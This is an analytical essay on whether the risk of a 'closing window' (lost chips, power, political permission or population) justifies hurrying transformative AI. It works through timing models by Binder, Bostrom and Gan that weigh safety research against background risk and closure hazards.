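# Whether a closing window is a reason to hurry transformative AI

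## What the closing-window argument says

The closing-window argument is a case for building transformative AI soon. A closing window is a period in which people can do something that later becomes impossible or much harder. AI development depends on advanced chips, electric power, investors' money, data, skilled people and political permission. These may not last, so a world that waits too long could become unable to build transformative AI at all.

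The term "transformative AI" comes from the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do roughly any mental work a person can, or superintelligence, which means AI far beyond the best human minds. Because readers tended to picture something too small, Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The threshold remains vague, but it is high.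 *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places AI surveillance far below it, even if that surveillance might irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent.

Nobody had built such a system by December 2026, but AI was already speeding up AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Building on that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only even odds of that happening before 2029. If these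 forecasters are roughly right, transformative AI will arrive too early for a shortage that begins in the 2040s to stop it, and only a long, deliberate halt would delay it past most of the windows that people worry about.

The argument predates the current AI boom. RWallace (2009) made it about technology in general in *Why safety is not safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Chinese fleets reached East Africa in the 15th century but had vanished by the 16th, for political reasons that historians still dispute. Other civilisations carried on where China stopped. RWallace feared that in a globalised world there may soon be no separate civilisation left to do this, and that if the present window closes, nobody can know "whether it will ever open again".

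### The five premises

RWallace's essay runs several claims together. Applied to AI and taken apart, the argument needs five:

1. Closure: some condition that people need in order to build transformative AI will lapse.
2. Timing: the condition will lapse before transformative AI exists if the world delays, but not if the world hurries.
3. Permanence: once it has lapsed, it will stay that way long enough to lose much of the technology's value.
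4. Trade-off: hurrying adds less risk than it removes.
5. No alternative: nothing cheaper than hurrying would keep the condition in place.

The conclusion is that the world should hurry. It follows only if all five hold.

The closure premise, more than the argument's other premises, needs to name the specific condition that will end, and AI development must be unable to proceed without that condition. If one group of investors leaves and another takes its place, the window has not closed. When the closing date is uncertain, the useful quantity is the closure hazard, the chance per year that the window closes given that it is still open. At a constant hazard of 1% a year, a window has about a 90% chance of staying open for ten years.

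A closing window is a reason to hurry only if hurrying would bring transformative AI before the window closes and waiting would not. Suppose transformative AI would arrive in 2032 if the world rushed and in 2040 if it did not. If the window closes in 2050, AI arrives in time either way, and if it closes in 2029, AI arrives too late either way. Rushing helps only if the window closes between 2032 and 2040. The argument therefore depends on the chance that the window closes in that gap, which may be far smaller than the chance that it closes some day. It also depends on whether hurrying can change the arrival date. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that anyone can change it much, because he thinks it depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment that competition already drives.

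How long a window must stay closed before the delay amounts to a permanent loss depends on whose interests count. Bostrom distinguishes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, from the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist. If a window closes for a century and then reopens, the loss is small on the impersonal view, since nearly everyone who could benefit is still to come. On the person-affecting view, it is about as bad as a permanent closure, because almost all the people who count will have died.

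*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* makes the impersonal case by comparing two futures. In one, misaligned AI (AI whose goals are not those its makers intended) destroys humanity this century, and the value of the future is zero. In the other, humanity never develops advanced AI, survives for 100,000 years at about today's level of welfare, and then dies out in a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid strike, having realised perhaps a billionth of its potential. Measured against a future that realises half of that potential, the two losses are almost equal. The arithmetic is correct, but the billionth is an assumption, reflecting the essay's claim that settling space and achieving abundance on that scale are practically out of reach without advanced AI. The comparison also assumes that humanity never develops advanced AI, so it does not apply to a civilisation that develops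 it in 2300 instead of 2035.

Under the essay's argument, the stagnation would be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), gave examples of such a loss, including a collapse too deep for anyone ever to rebuild and a totalitarian regime with no way out. Permanent stagnation reasonably fits the definition too, but whether a real stagnation would last is a factual question, and RWallace's first readers disagreed about it. One held that a fallen civilisation could not rise again because industry has emptied the surface mines. Another replied that the wreckage of the old cities would make better ore than any natural deposit.

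The trade-off in this premise is between two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in its present condition, while transition risk is the one-off danger of the step to transformative AI itself. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates state risk with asteroids. Without any defence, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. The chance that a window closes accumulates in the same way. Transition risk does not grow merely because the step comes later, and it shrinks if safety researchers use the time well.

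An invented example shows how the two combine. Let the closure hazard be 1% a year, and suppose that five more years of safety work would bring the risk of catastrophe at the transition down to 10%. The window survives the five years with a probability of 0.951, so waiting succeeds with a probability of 0.951 × 0.90, or 85.6%. Hurrying does better only if the hurried transition carries a risk below 14.4%. (The sum treats a closed window and a catastrophe as equally bad, which is roughly what the comparison of the two futures would license if the closure were permanent.)

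Opponents of haste also have to weigh the risks of waiting, since they cannot assume that the present is safe. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power: demand for energy kept growing, so delaying reactors led to more coal use. But according to the same post, stasis may be more or less dangerous than progress in a given case, and people who agree that it has risks can still disagree about whether to speed up or shut everything down. *State vs. step risk* leans towards caution, because human activity accounts for a much greater share of total existential risk than nature does and, on the entry's account, most of that share comes from transitions. That last inference is loose, since nuclear arsenals are man-made, yet the danger from them accumulates year by year, like the danger from asteroids.

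Someone who accepts the other four premises may still reject the conclusion because a better remedy exists. If people fear that a ban will never end, governments could write an expiry date into it. If they fear a shortage of electricity, governments could build power stations. The comparison in this premise has to include risk as well as money, because an expensive programme that keeps the condition in place without changing transition risk may be much better overall than a rush.

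### Three claims that sound similar

Writers who press for speed often cite the deaths that occur during delay alongside the closing window. Bostrom, who likens superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, says disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day. If aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each day of delay would mean many avoidable deaths. But those deaths add up whether or not a window ever closes, and only until the technology arrives. RWallace treated the two as separate reasons for speed, citing more than fifty million deaths a year for lack of better technology and then naming the closing window as the most important reason.

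An ongoing loss from delay can be irreversible and still be small. Ord observes in *The Precipice* that whole galaxies recede permanently beyond humanity's reach every year. He does not think this justifies a rush towards intergalactic travel, because the yearly loss is small relative to what remains.

The fear that a rival may build transformative AI first is about one country or company losing the chance to be first while others can still build it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage" and that authoritarian states could use it for world conquest. Humanity's window would close only if nobody could build transformative AI any longer. A conquest that nobody could ever reverse would still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, but it would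 be a catastrophe of the transition. Evidence that a rival is close behind is, if anything, evidence that humanity's window is open.

Waiting may also make the later step more abrupt. A pause, meaning a deliberate halt to frontier AI development that is meant to be temporary, could create an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that would let AI jump ahead once the pause ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. In his scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving during the halt, and when it lifts, AI advances explosively in a world that has had no practice living with weaker systems. Transformative AI still arrives, but humanity loses the chance to approach it gradually. People who want to slow AI down also use the image of a closing window. An article in TIME on the risks of AGI warned that "the window for action may be rapidly closing", referring to regulation.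 The same image can therefore be used to argue for hurrying AI or for slowing it down, depending on what the window is for.

### Five cases

Four questions distinguish the cases that people call a closing window. "Compute" in the first row means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.

| Case | Who loses the chance? | What do they lose? | For how long? | Can anyone keep it open? |
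|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power limits slow the growth of compute | Everyone | Speed | Until new supply arrives | Yes, by building power plants and grids |
| Governments agree a worldwide ban | Everyone | Permission to build | As long as enforcement lasts | Yes, with an end date or conditions for lifting it |
| World population halves | Everyone | Researchers, and the economy that pays for them | Generations, perhaps centuries | In part, by raising birth rates or automating work |
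| A rival takes the lead | One country or company | Being first | Possibly for good | Yes, by regaining the lead or by agreement |
| Chips pile up during a pause | Everyone | A gradual approach | For good, once the jump has happened | Yes, by limiting chips as well |

Power limits affect everyone, but they wouldn't permanently close humanity's window for building transformative AI. If they capped the growth of compute, existing chips would keep running and researchers could still improve their methods. *What happens if we have another AI winter* raises the same possibility about a slump in AI funding, which could just mean AGI in 2040 instead of 2030. A slowdown of this kind doesn't close the window by itself. It matters to the argument only because it delays AI to a point where some other condition might have lapsed.

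The argument applies better to a worldwide ban than to any other case in the table. A ban could stop everyone at once, and Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium may become permanent. He thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international prohibition, because development could then continue nowhere. Such a prohibition would create by law the situation RWallace describes, in which nobody is left outside to carry on. A pause by the leading company alone ends once a competitor catches up. Some agreed delays are also meant to end. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The dispute over a plan like that is whether the governments would really let the delay end.

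Population decline also threatens everyone, and it could last much longer than a power shortage. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that falling fertility will halt innovation, plausibly for many centuries, unless cheap human-level AI comes first. He reasons that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. If so, halving the population would halve the rate of innovation, provided output fell by the same proportion, and innovation would halt only if the decline continued.

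The rival's lead is the only row in which just one actor loses, and a government that treats its own window as humanity's will overstate what the world would lose by waiting. If chips pile up during a pause, everyone loses some safety, but not the technology. In Bostrom's extreme version, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run superintelligence, and nobody could govern it after that. Fear of that outcome is a reason to avoid a badly designed pause, but a pause that also restricted the supply of chips would address much of that fear.

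## How much a closing window should change the best date

The trade-off premise requires that hurrying add less risk than it removes. On the impersonal view, the case for hurrying can seem overwhelming even without a closing window. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support people. Even if all of them were biological humans, each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. A utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible would therefore seem bound to put faster technology ahead of almost everything else.

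Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore judged that one point of safety was worth a delay of over ten million years. People can realistically shift the date by only years or decades, so on this view almost any effect on the risk outweighs the effect on the date.

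This rules out mere delay as a reason to hurry, but not permanent closure. If losing transformative AI for good would be an existential catastrophe, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of permanent closure is as bad as the same increase in the chance of extinction.

A closure that ends after a century falls in between. The delay itself hardly matters, since a century is a ten-millionth of a billion years, but humanity also has to survive it. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, the chance of one within the century is about 9.5%. The closure therefore reduces the future's expected value by roughly a tenth, almost entirely because of this risk. Safety research that continued during the century would offset some of that loss. A thousand-year closure would reduce the expected value by about 63%.

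The figure of 0.1% a year is a convention. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it for the present day in its simulation because it matches an often-cited figure from Stern (2007). Nature contributes very little of this risk. The paper cites an estimate that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 a year. It also shows that if technology stagnates for ever while the yearly risk stays above zero, catastrophe is certain in the end. At 0.1% a year, a stagnant civilisation would last a thousand years on average, which is why a permanent closure comes close to a total loss on Bostrom's scale.

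According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Bostrom's arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste* rests on four assumptions: two galaxies are worth twice as much as one, existing people are replaceable at no great moral cost, delay does not make the eventual civilisation less valuable, and distant benefits count as much as near ones. The essay disputes the third in particular. If human values are so fragile that a slightly misaligned AI would ruin the future, a million years of cultural and biological change might ruin it too. This is a good objection to waiting a million years, but it has little force against a delay of twenty. The second assumption matters more for short delays, and anyone who rejects it will put much more weight on the people who die during the delay.

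### The best date when nothing closes

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis out of his 2026 paper on timing, but the paper describes a minimalist 2021 model by Damon Binder that provides the core of one. The model assumes that humanity can launch a superintelligent system whenever it chooses, and that the launch ends in either lasting success or extinction.

Let L be the yearly background risk, meaning the chance that something else destroys humanity while it waits. Let q(t) be the transition risk if the launch happens at date t. Humanity survives until t with probability exp(−Lt), and the launch then succeeds with probability 1 − q(t). The overall chance of success is

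V(t) = exp(−Lt) × (1 − q(t)).

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a proportion L and raises the second, because safety research has had another year. Waiting pays as long as the proportional gain in the second factor is larger than L. If q′ is the yearly change in q, which is negative while the risk is falling, the condition is

−q′(t) / (1 − q(t)) > L.

Now suppose that safety work cuts the transition risk at a constant rate e, so that the risk falls by eq a year. The gain from waiting equals its cost when eq = L(1 − q), which rearranges to

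q = L / (L + e).

Humanity should wait until the risk falls to that level, then launch. If e is 0.1, so that risk falls by about 10% a year, and L is 0.1%, it should launch when the risk has dropped to 1%. Starting from 30%, that takes 34 years. The overall chance of success is then 96%, compared with 70% for launching at once.

The starting risk affects how long to wait but not the risk at which to stop waiting. As long as L stays above some positive minimum, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system, because waiting for ever means certain failure. The gains from waiting also shrink over time. The first five years cut the risk from 30% to 18%, while the last five before the best date cut it only from 1.6% to 1%.

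### Adding a closure hazard

Binder's model has no closing window. The extension below and its numbers are this report's own calculations. Let x be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, h the closure hazard, and c the share of the future's value that a closure destroys. Each year of waiting then loses, in expectation, about x + ch of the future's value, so L becomes x + ch and the launch rule keeps its form. The table uses e = 0.1, x = 0.1% and a starting risk of 30%.

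| Closure hazard per year | Value a closure destroys | Launch when transition risk has fallen to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% | 34 years |
| 0.2% | All of it | 3% | 23 years |
| 2% | A tenth | 3% | 23 years |
| 2% | Half | 10% | 11 years |
| 2% | All of it | 17% | 5.5 years |
| 5% | All of it | 34%, so at once | None |

(The sum x + ch is exact when a closure destroys everything. With partial losses it overstates the hurry somewhat, because a window that has closed cannot close again. The exact wait for a 2% hazard and a loss of one tenth is 26 years.)

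If a window has a 2% chance each year of closing, and its closing means total loss, the best launch date is almost three decades earlier and a 17% risk of catastrophe becomes worth accepting. If the same window reopens after a century, its closing does about a tenth of the damage, and the date moves by only 11 years or less. The formula multiplies the chance of closing by the loss, so permanence matters as much as probability, and a window that is ten times as likely to close is no more urgent if its closing does a tenth of the damage.

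Even in the 2% row, the best plan includes more than five years of safety work. An immediate launch at 30% risk would be justified only if the hazard of permanent closure exceeded about 4% a year.

People who agree about the window can still disagree about whether to hurry, because the starting risk of 30% is only one of many estimates. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) took 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and also gave lower estimates: 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. With a 2% hazard of total loss, someone who starts at 5% or 10% is already below the 17% threshold and should launch at once, while someone who starts at 75% should wait about 15 years.

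They might also disagree about how fast safety research works. The next table keeps the 30% starting risk and varies only e.

| Rate of safety progress, e | Wait with no closure hazard | Wait with a 2% hazard of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92 years | None |
| 0.05 | 55 years | 3 months |
| 0.1 | 34 years | 5.5 years |
| 0.3 | 15 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years |

The window hardly matters when safety research is quick, because the world can make the transition safe before much closure risk has built up. If research is slow, the window determines whether it is best to wait for most of a century or not at all. Nobody knows which row applies because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan fits a model to the AI Futures Project's example and gets a figure near the bottom row, with a month of research at a laboratory's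 usual level of effort removing 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure follows from the judgments in the example and is not evidence that research works that well.

Delaying transformative AI doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe if nobody uses the extra time. One of the rules Gan models reserves most of a company's computing power for customers and safety research, which slows development by a year. If the research yields nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models operate for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a related case, where each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster. Going slower then delays any disaster without making it less likely.

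### A break-even for a single delay

Someone who distrusts all these rates can compare two options directly. Suppose that five years' delay would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 12%. Success becomes 88% likely instead of 80%, provided the window stays open. The delay pays unless the chance of permanent closure during those five years is above

1 − 0.80/0.88 = 9.1%,

or about 1.9% a year. Only closures between the two launch dates count towards the 9%.

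The break-even chance of closure depends on how much the delay reduces the risk and how much of the future's value a closure would destroy. If five years brought the risk down only from 20% to 18%, a 2.4% chance of permanent closure would make the delay a mistake. If a closure destroyed half of the future's value, the original delay would be worthwhile up to an 18% chance of closure, and if it destroyed a tenth, up to 91%.

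Some views imply much larger safety gains. In the worked example that Gan borrowed, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed. A regime in which independent assessors cap each company's risk might reduce it to around 40%. Gan treats that regime as equivalent to a one-year pause. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the pause would be worthwhile unless it carried more than a 58% chance of closing the window for good. The AI Futures Project offered them only "for the sake of example", but they show how little a closing window matters to someone who thinks the risk is very high and a year would greatly reduce it.

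Gan's model gives a similar answer month by month. The model covers the 18 months between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. A month of delay helps when it removes more hazard from the rest of the path than it adds by running the present model for another month. Gan measures both as cumulative hazard, in which a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to 1.386. At the start of the period, a month of research removes about 0.119 and adds 0.002, a net gain of 0.117. A closure hazard of 2% a year would reduce that gain by less than 0.002. If the starting risk is 5% instead of 75%, and the rate of learning is the same, the net gain falls to about 0.004 a month, and a closure hazard of roughly 5% a year would cancel it.

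In the same scenario, a month of delay stops being worthwhile after month 15.9, because by then the model in use is itself dangerous and little of the path remains to protect. The AI Futures Project argues instead that time is more valuable late in the process, because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Gan's calculations partly reconcile these views. If research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, a twelve-month pause does the most good at the very beginning. If stronger models make research three times as productive, and half of what people learned early doesn't apply to those models, the best time to start the pause is about month nine. If the hazard of the window closing is constant, each year of waiting carries the same risk of closure, so the world should wait when it would learn the most.

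### A known deadline is different from a hazard

The tables are based on the same probability of the window closing each year. If everybody instead knew that it would stay open until 2050 and then close for good, the only downside of waiting until then would be the background risk. The best plan would therefore be the same as without a closing window, except that any wait would have to end by 2050. With e = 0.1, a transition risk of 30% at the end of 2026 would fall to about 3% just before the deadline.

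If the window has a constant 2% chance per year of closing permanently, the best time to launch is after 5.5 years, even though the window has only about a 38% chance of closing before 2050. A certain closure with a known date can therefore justify less hurry than a possible one. A deadline later than the best date for a window that never closes, such as 2070, would not change when to launch.

A known deadline requires only that work start early enough to finish in time. If the system takes five years to build, work has to start by 2045, or earlier if large projects tend to overrun.

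Gan's model includes a deadline of this kind, but only for one actor. The leading country can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. Among pauses of the sort Gan compares, followed by the same course of development, either no pause or the full year is always at least as good as any length in between. So if waiting to learn is worthwhile at all, it is worth waiting the full year.

A short deadline may still leave too little time to make the technology safe. In Gan's scenario, the regulator also promises to keep the hazard below about 5% a month. Without any protection, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure, no policy can meet both the limit and the deadline. Unless someone finds better safety methods or a less hazardous design, the regulator then has to give up one of them, and the arithmetic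 doesn't establish that it should be the safety limit.

Most real conditions fall somewhere between a deadline and a constant hazard. A slow decline that people can forecast is closer to a deadline, because the hazard is near zero today and higher later. It gives a reason to prepare, but a reason to hurry only if the work needs all the time that remains. A political shock that could come in any year is closer to a constant hazard and gives a stronger reason to act early.

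### What the model leaves out

Binder's model treats every failure as extinction. Some failures could be worse, such as a future full of suffering that nobody can end. If the average failed transition is as bad as success is good, the acceptable risk in the row with a 2% hazard of total loss falls from 17% to 9%, and the best wait grows from 5.5 years to about 12. Closures can also be worse than the absence of AI, for example if a permanent tyranny enforces them, and this makes the best date earlier.

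The model also assumes that success makes humanity safe for a very long time. Thorstad, in a paper that Harris summarises, argues that efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe are worth less in a very dangerous world than in a fairly safe one. If large risks persist after a success, the future it secures is short and so less valuable. For the same reason, a closed window would do less harm. If transformative AI made life twice as good but no safer from year to year, losing the technology for good would remove half of the future's value instead of nearly all of it.

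The rates are uncertain, and planning around their average gives a slightly wrong date. Suppose the hazard of total loss is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, for an average of 1%. The best wait under a constant 1% hazard would be 11 years, but here it is 12, because each year the window stays open is evidence that the hazard is zero. Ignoring a real hazard is also a worse mistake in this example than planning for one that doesn't exist, at least for people who fix the date in advance. Waiting 34 years when the hazard is 2% lowers the chance of success from a possible 74% to 48%, while launching after 5.5 years when there is no hazard lowers it from a possible 96% to 82%. Bostrom argues in the 2026 paper that when safety is uncertain and tests can reveal more about it, people should let the launch date depend on the results instead of fixing it in advance. The same holds for a window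 that people can monitor, unless it could close without warning.

The most serious omission is any effect of speed on x and h. Rushed development may cause accidents, and an accident could provoke the ban that people were rushing to avoid. Suppose that a hurried programme takes three years and has a 4% chance of closure each year, while a careful one takes eight years and has a 1% chance each year. The hurried programme has an 11.5% chance of losing the window, compared with 7.7% for the careful one, even before counting the difference in transition risk.

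## The window that closes for people alive today

Deaths while the world waits for transformative AI hardly affect the best launch date on the impersonal view, but they largely determine it on the person-affecting view, because everyone who counts on that view is already alive and may die before the technology arrives. Each of these people has a window that closes at death, whatever happens to chips or politics. In a 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom works out which launch date would serve them best.

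Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, with the disease standing for ordinary mortality. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it a small daily risk adds up until the patient dies. Such a patient may reasonably accept a dangerous operation or wait a while for a better surgeon. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some opponents of haste use, because a healthy person gains nothing by playing Russian roulette.

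### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

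(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

The 1,400 years is an assumption in this calculation, and nobody has shown that such medicine is possible. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) called the figure theoretical. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

### How long to wait

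The comparison changes once people can wait for a safer launch. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. Here m0 is 1/40, or 0.025, and m1 is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. Let p0 be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). A launch after t years then carries a risk of p0 × exp(−rt), and a person alive today can expect to live for another

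E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0 t)) / m0 + exp(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 exp(−rt)) / m1

years. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the risk at which to stop waiting, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), and the best launch date:

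t* = (1/r) × ln( p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ).

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best plan is to launch at once.

Suppose research removes 10% of the risk each year, so that r is 0.105. The acceptable risk is then 18.6%. The wait is about 8 months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. In the second case, waiting raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. The rule resembles Binder's, but the danger in waiting is ordinary death instead of existential risk, and the acceptable risk is much higher. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and similar safety progress, Binder's rule was to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

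Bostrom's model has no chance that the window closes for everyone, but it is easy to add one. Let h be the closure hazard, and suppose that a closure leaves people with their ordinary 40 years. The acceptable risk becomes

(m0 + h)(1 − m1/m0) / (m0 + h + r).

With h at 2%, this is 0.045 × 0.971 / 0.150, or 29%. Research brings the risk down from 50% to 29% in ln(0.50/0.29)/0.105 years, so the wait shrinks from 9.4 years to about 5. If the risk starts at 20%, it is already below 29%, and the best choice is to launch immediately.

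The table applies both formulas to other rates of progress. The second column assumes no closure hazard.

| Risk removed per year | Launch when risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 50% with a 2% closure hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18 years | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 5.1 years |
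| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research advances at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, it makes AI safe enough within a few years. If it is very slow, people's chance of dying while they wait grows faster than the risk from AI falls.

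The constant death rate overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. A rate of 2.5% would kill 200 million of today's 8 billion people in a year, whereas the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. Most people with 40 years left will not die in the next ten. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 6%, and if the starting risk is 50%, it lengthens the wait to almost 20 years. (The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.) A 2% closure hazard would then cut the wait to about nine years. So the simple model overstates the case for hurrying on behalf of the living and understates how much a closing window would matter to them.

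### What moves the date

Bostrom adds three refinements. The waits below follow from his formulas, assuming research removes 10% of the risk a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
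| People are averse to gambling with their lifespan | About 1 year | 8.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few decades, which people would also lose if the launch failed. A better life after the launch gives people more reason to launch early, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, since waiting a little would improve the odds of ever reaching it. Risk aversion reflects people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, as few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom bases the degree of risk aversion on studies in health economics.

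Assuming a lifespan much longer than the paper's 1,400 years would change the results little. In the basic model with 10% progress, an unlimited lifespan would raise the acceptable risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Several readers of the paper called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one thought that a figure of a million would make immediate launch the answer in nearly every case.

How long people would live without AI matters much more. With the same progress and a starting risk of 50%, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects another sixty should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. If a life is more or less complete at seventy, the opposite follows, since an early launch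 then threatens the young and offers the old little. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Ordinary medicine could also keep these personal windows open for longer, so hurrying may not be the only option. If it halved the death rate, the 9.4-year wait would become 15 years. Bostrom gives a stronger example. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years for AI than they now lose by waiting ten. Critics complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change the answer so much. Bostrom replied that longevity research has made slow progress and that hardly anyone takes up cryonics, the freezing of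 the dead in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in either would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. Without a probability for such a breakthrough, the launch dates in the tables are best read as assuming that medicine does not improve.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The basic model assumes that safety research advances at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it will advance fastest just after someone develops a system capable of AGI and before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at the earlier pace, and very little after that.

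The acceptable risks in the table of waits show why this favours a short pause. While research is removing risk at a rate of 90% a year, it is better to keep waiting until the risk is as low as 1%. Once the rate falls to 5%, any risk below 32% is low enough to launch. The best pause therefore tends to end when the rapid progress does, and in most of Bostrom's scenarios it lasts from a few months to a few years. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, Bostrom's summary of the best approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would often be best to reach AGI sooner than planned and spend some of the time saved on the pause, when each month of research removes more risk.

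The first half of that advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. In Gan's model, a pause helps most at the very start if research is equally productive throughout. The second half requires someone who is able to stop, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is a few months ahead. Conditions could also worsen during the pause, for example if systems just short of AGI helped people make biological weapons. In Bostrom's calculations, doubling the death rate at that stage shortens the best pause only modestly.

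Bostrom also models a decision-maker who does not know how dangerous the system is. The starting risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A dangerous system therefore tends to fail repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches early after a run of passes and waits after failures. If the system was fairly safe to begin with, the average delay is usually a year or two. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

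### Who may take the risk

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for racing towards superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His main objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Haggstrom thinks that requiring unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban, may be too much to ask, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a step. Other critics made a similar point about the surgery comparison, since a patient can refuse an operation and nobody could opt out of a launch. Bostrom answered that a patient also needs to know the odds, and that people can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves the moral question open. His own results make that question harder, because a launch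 date that suits the dying imposes a risk on the young that they would do better to postpone.

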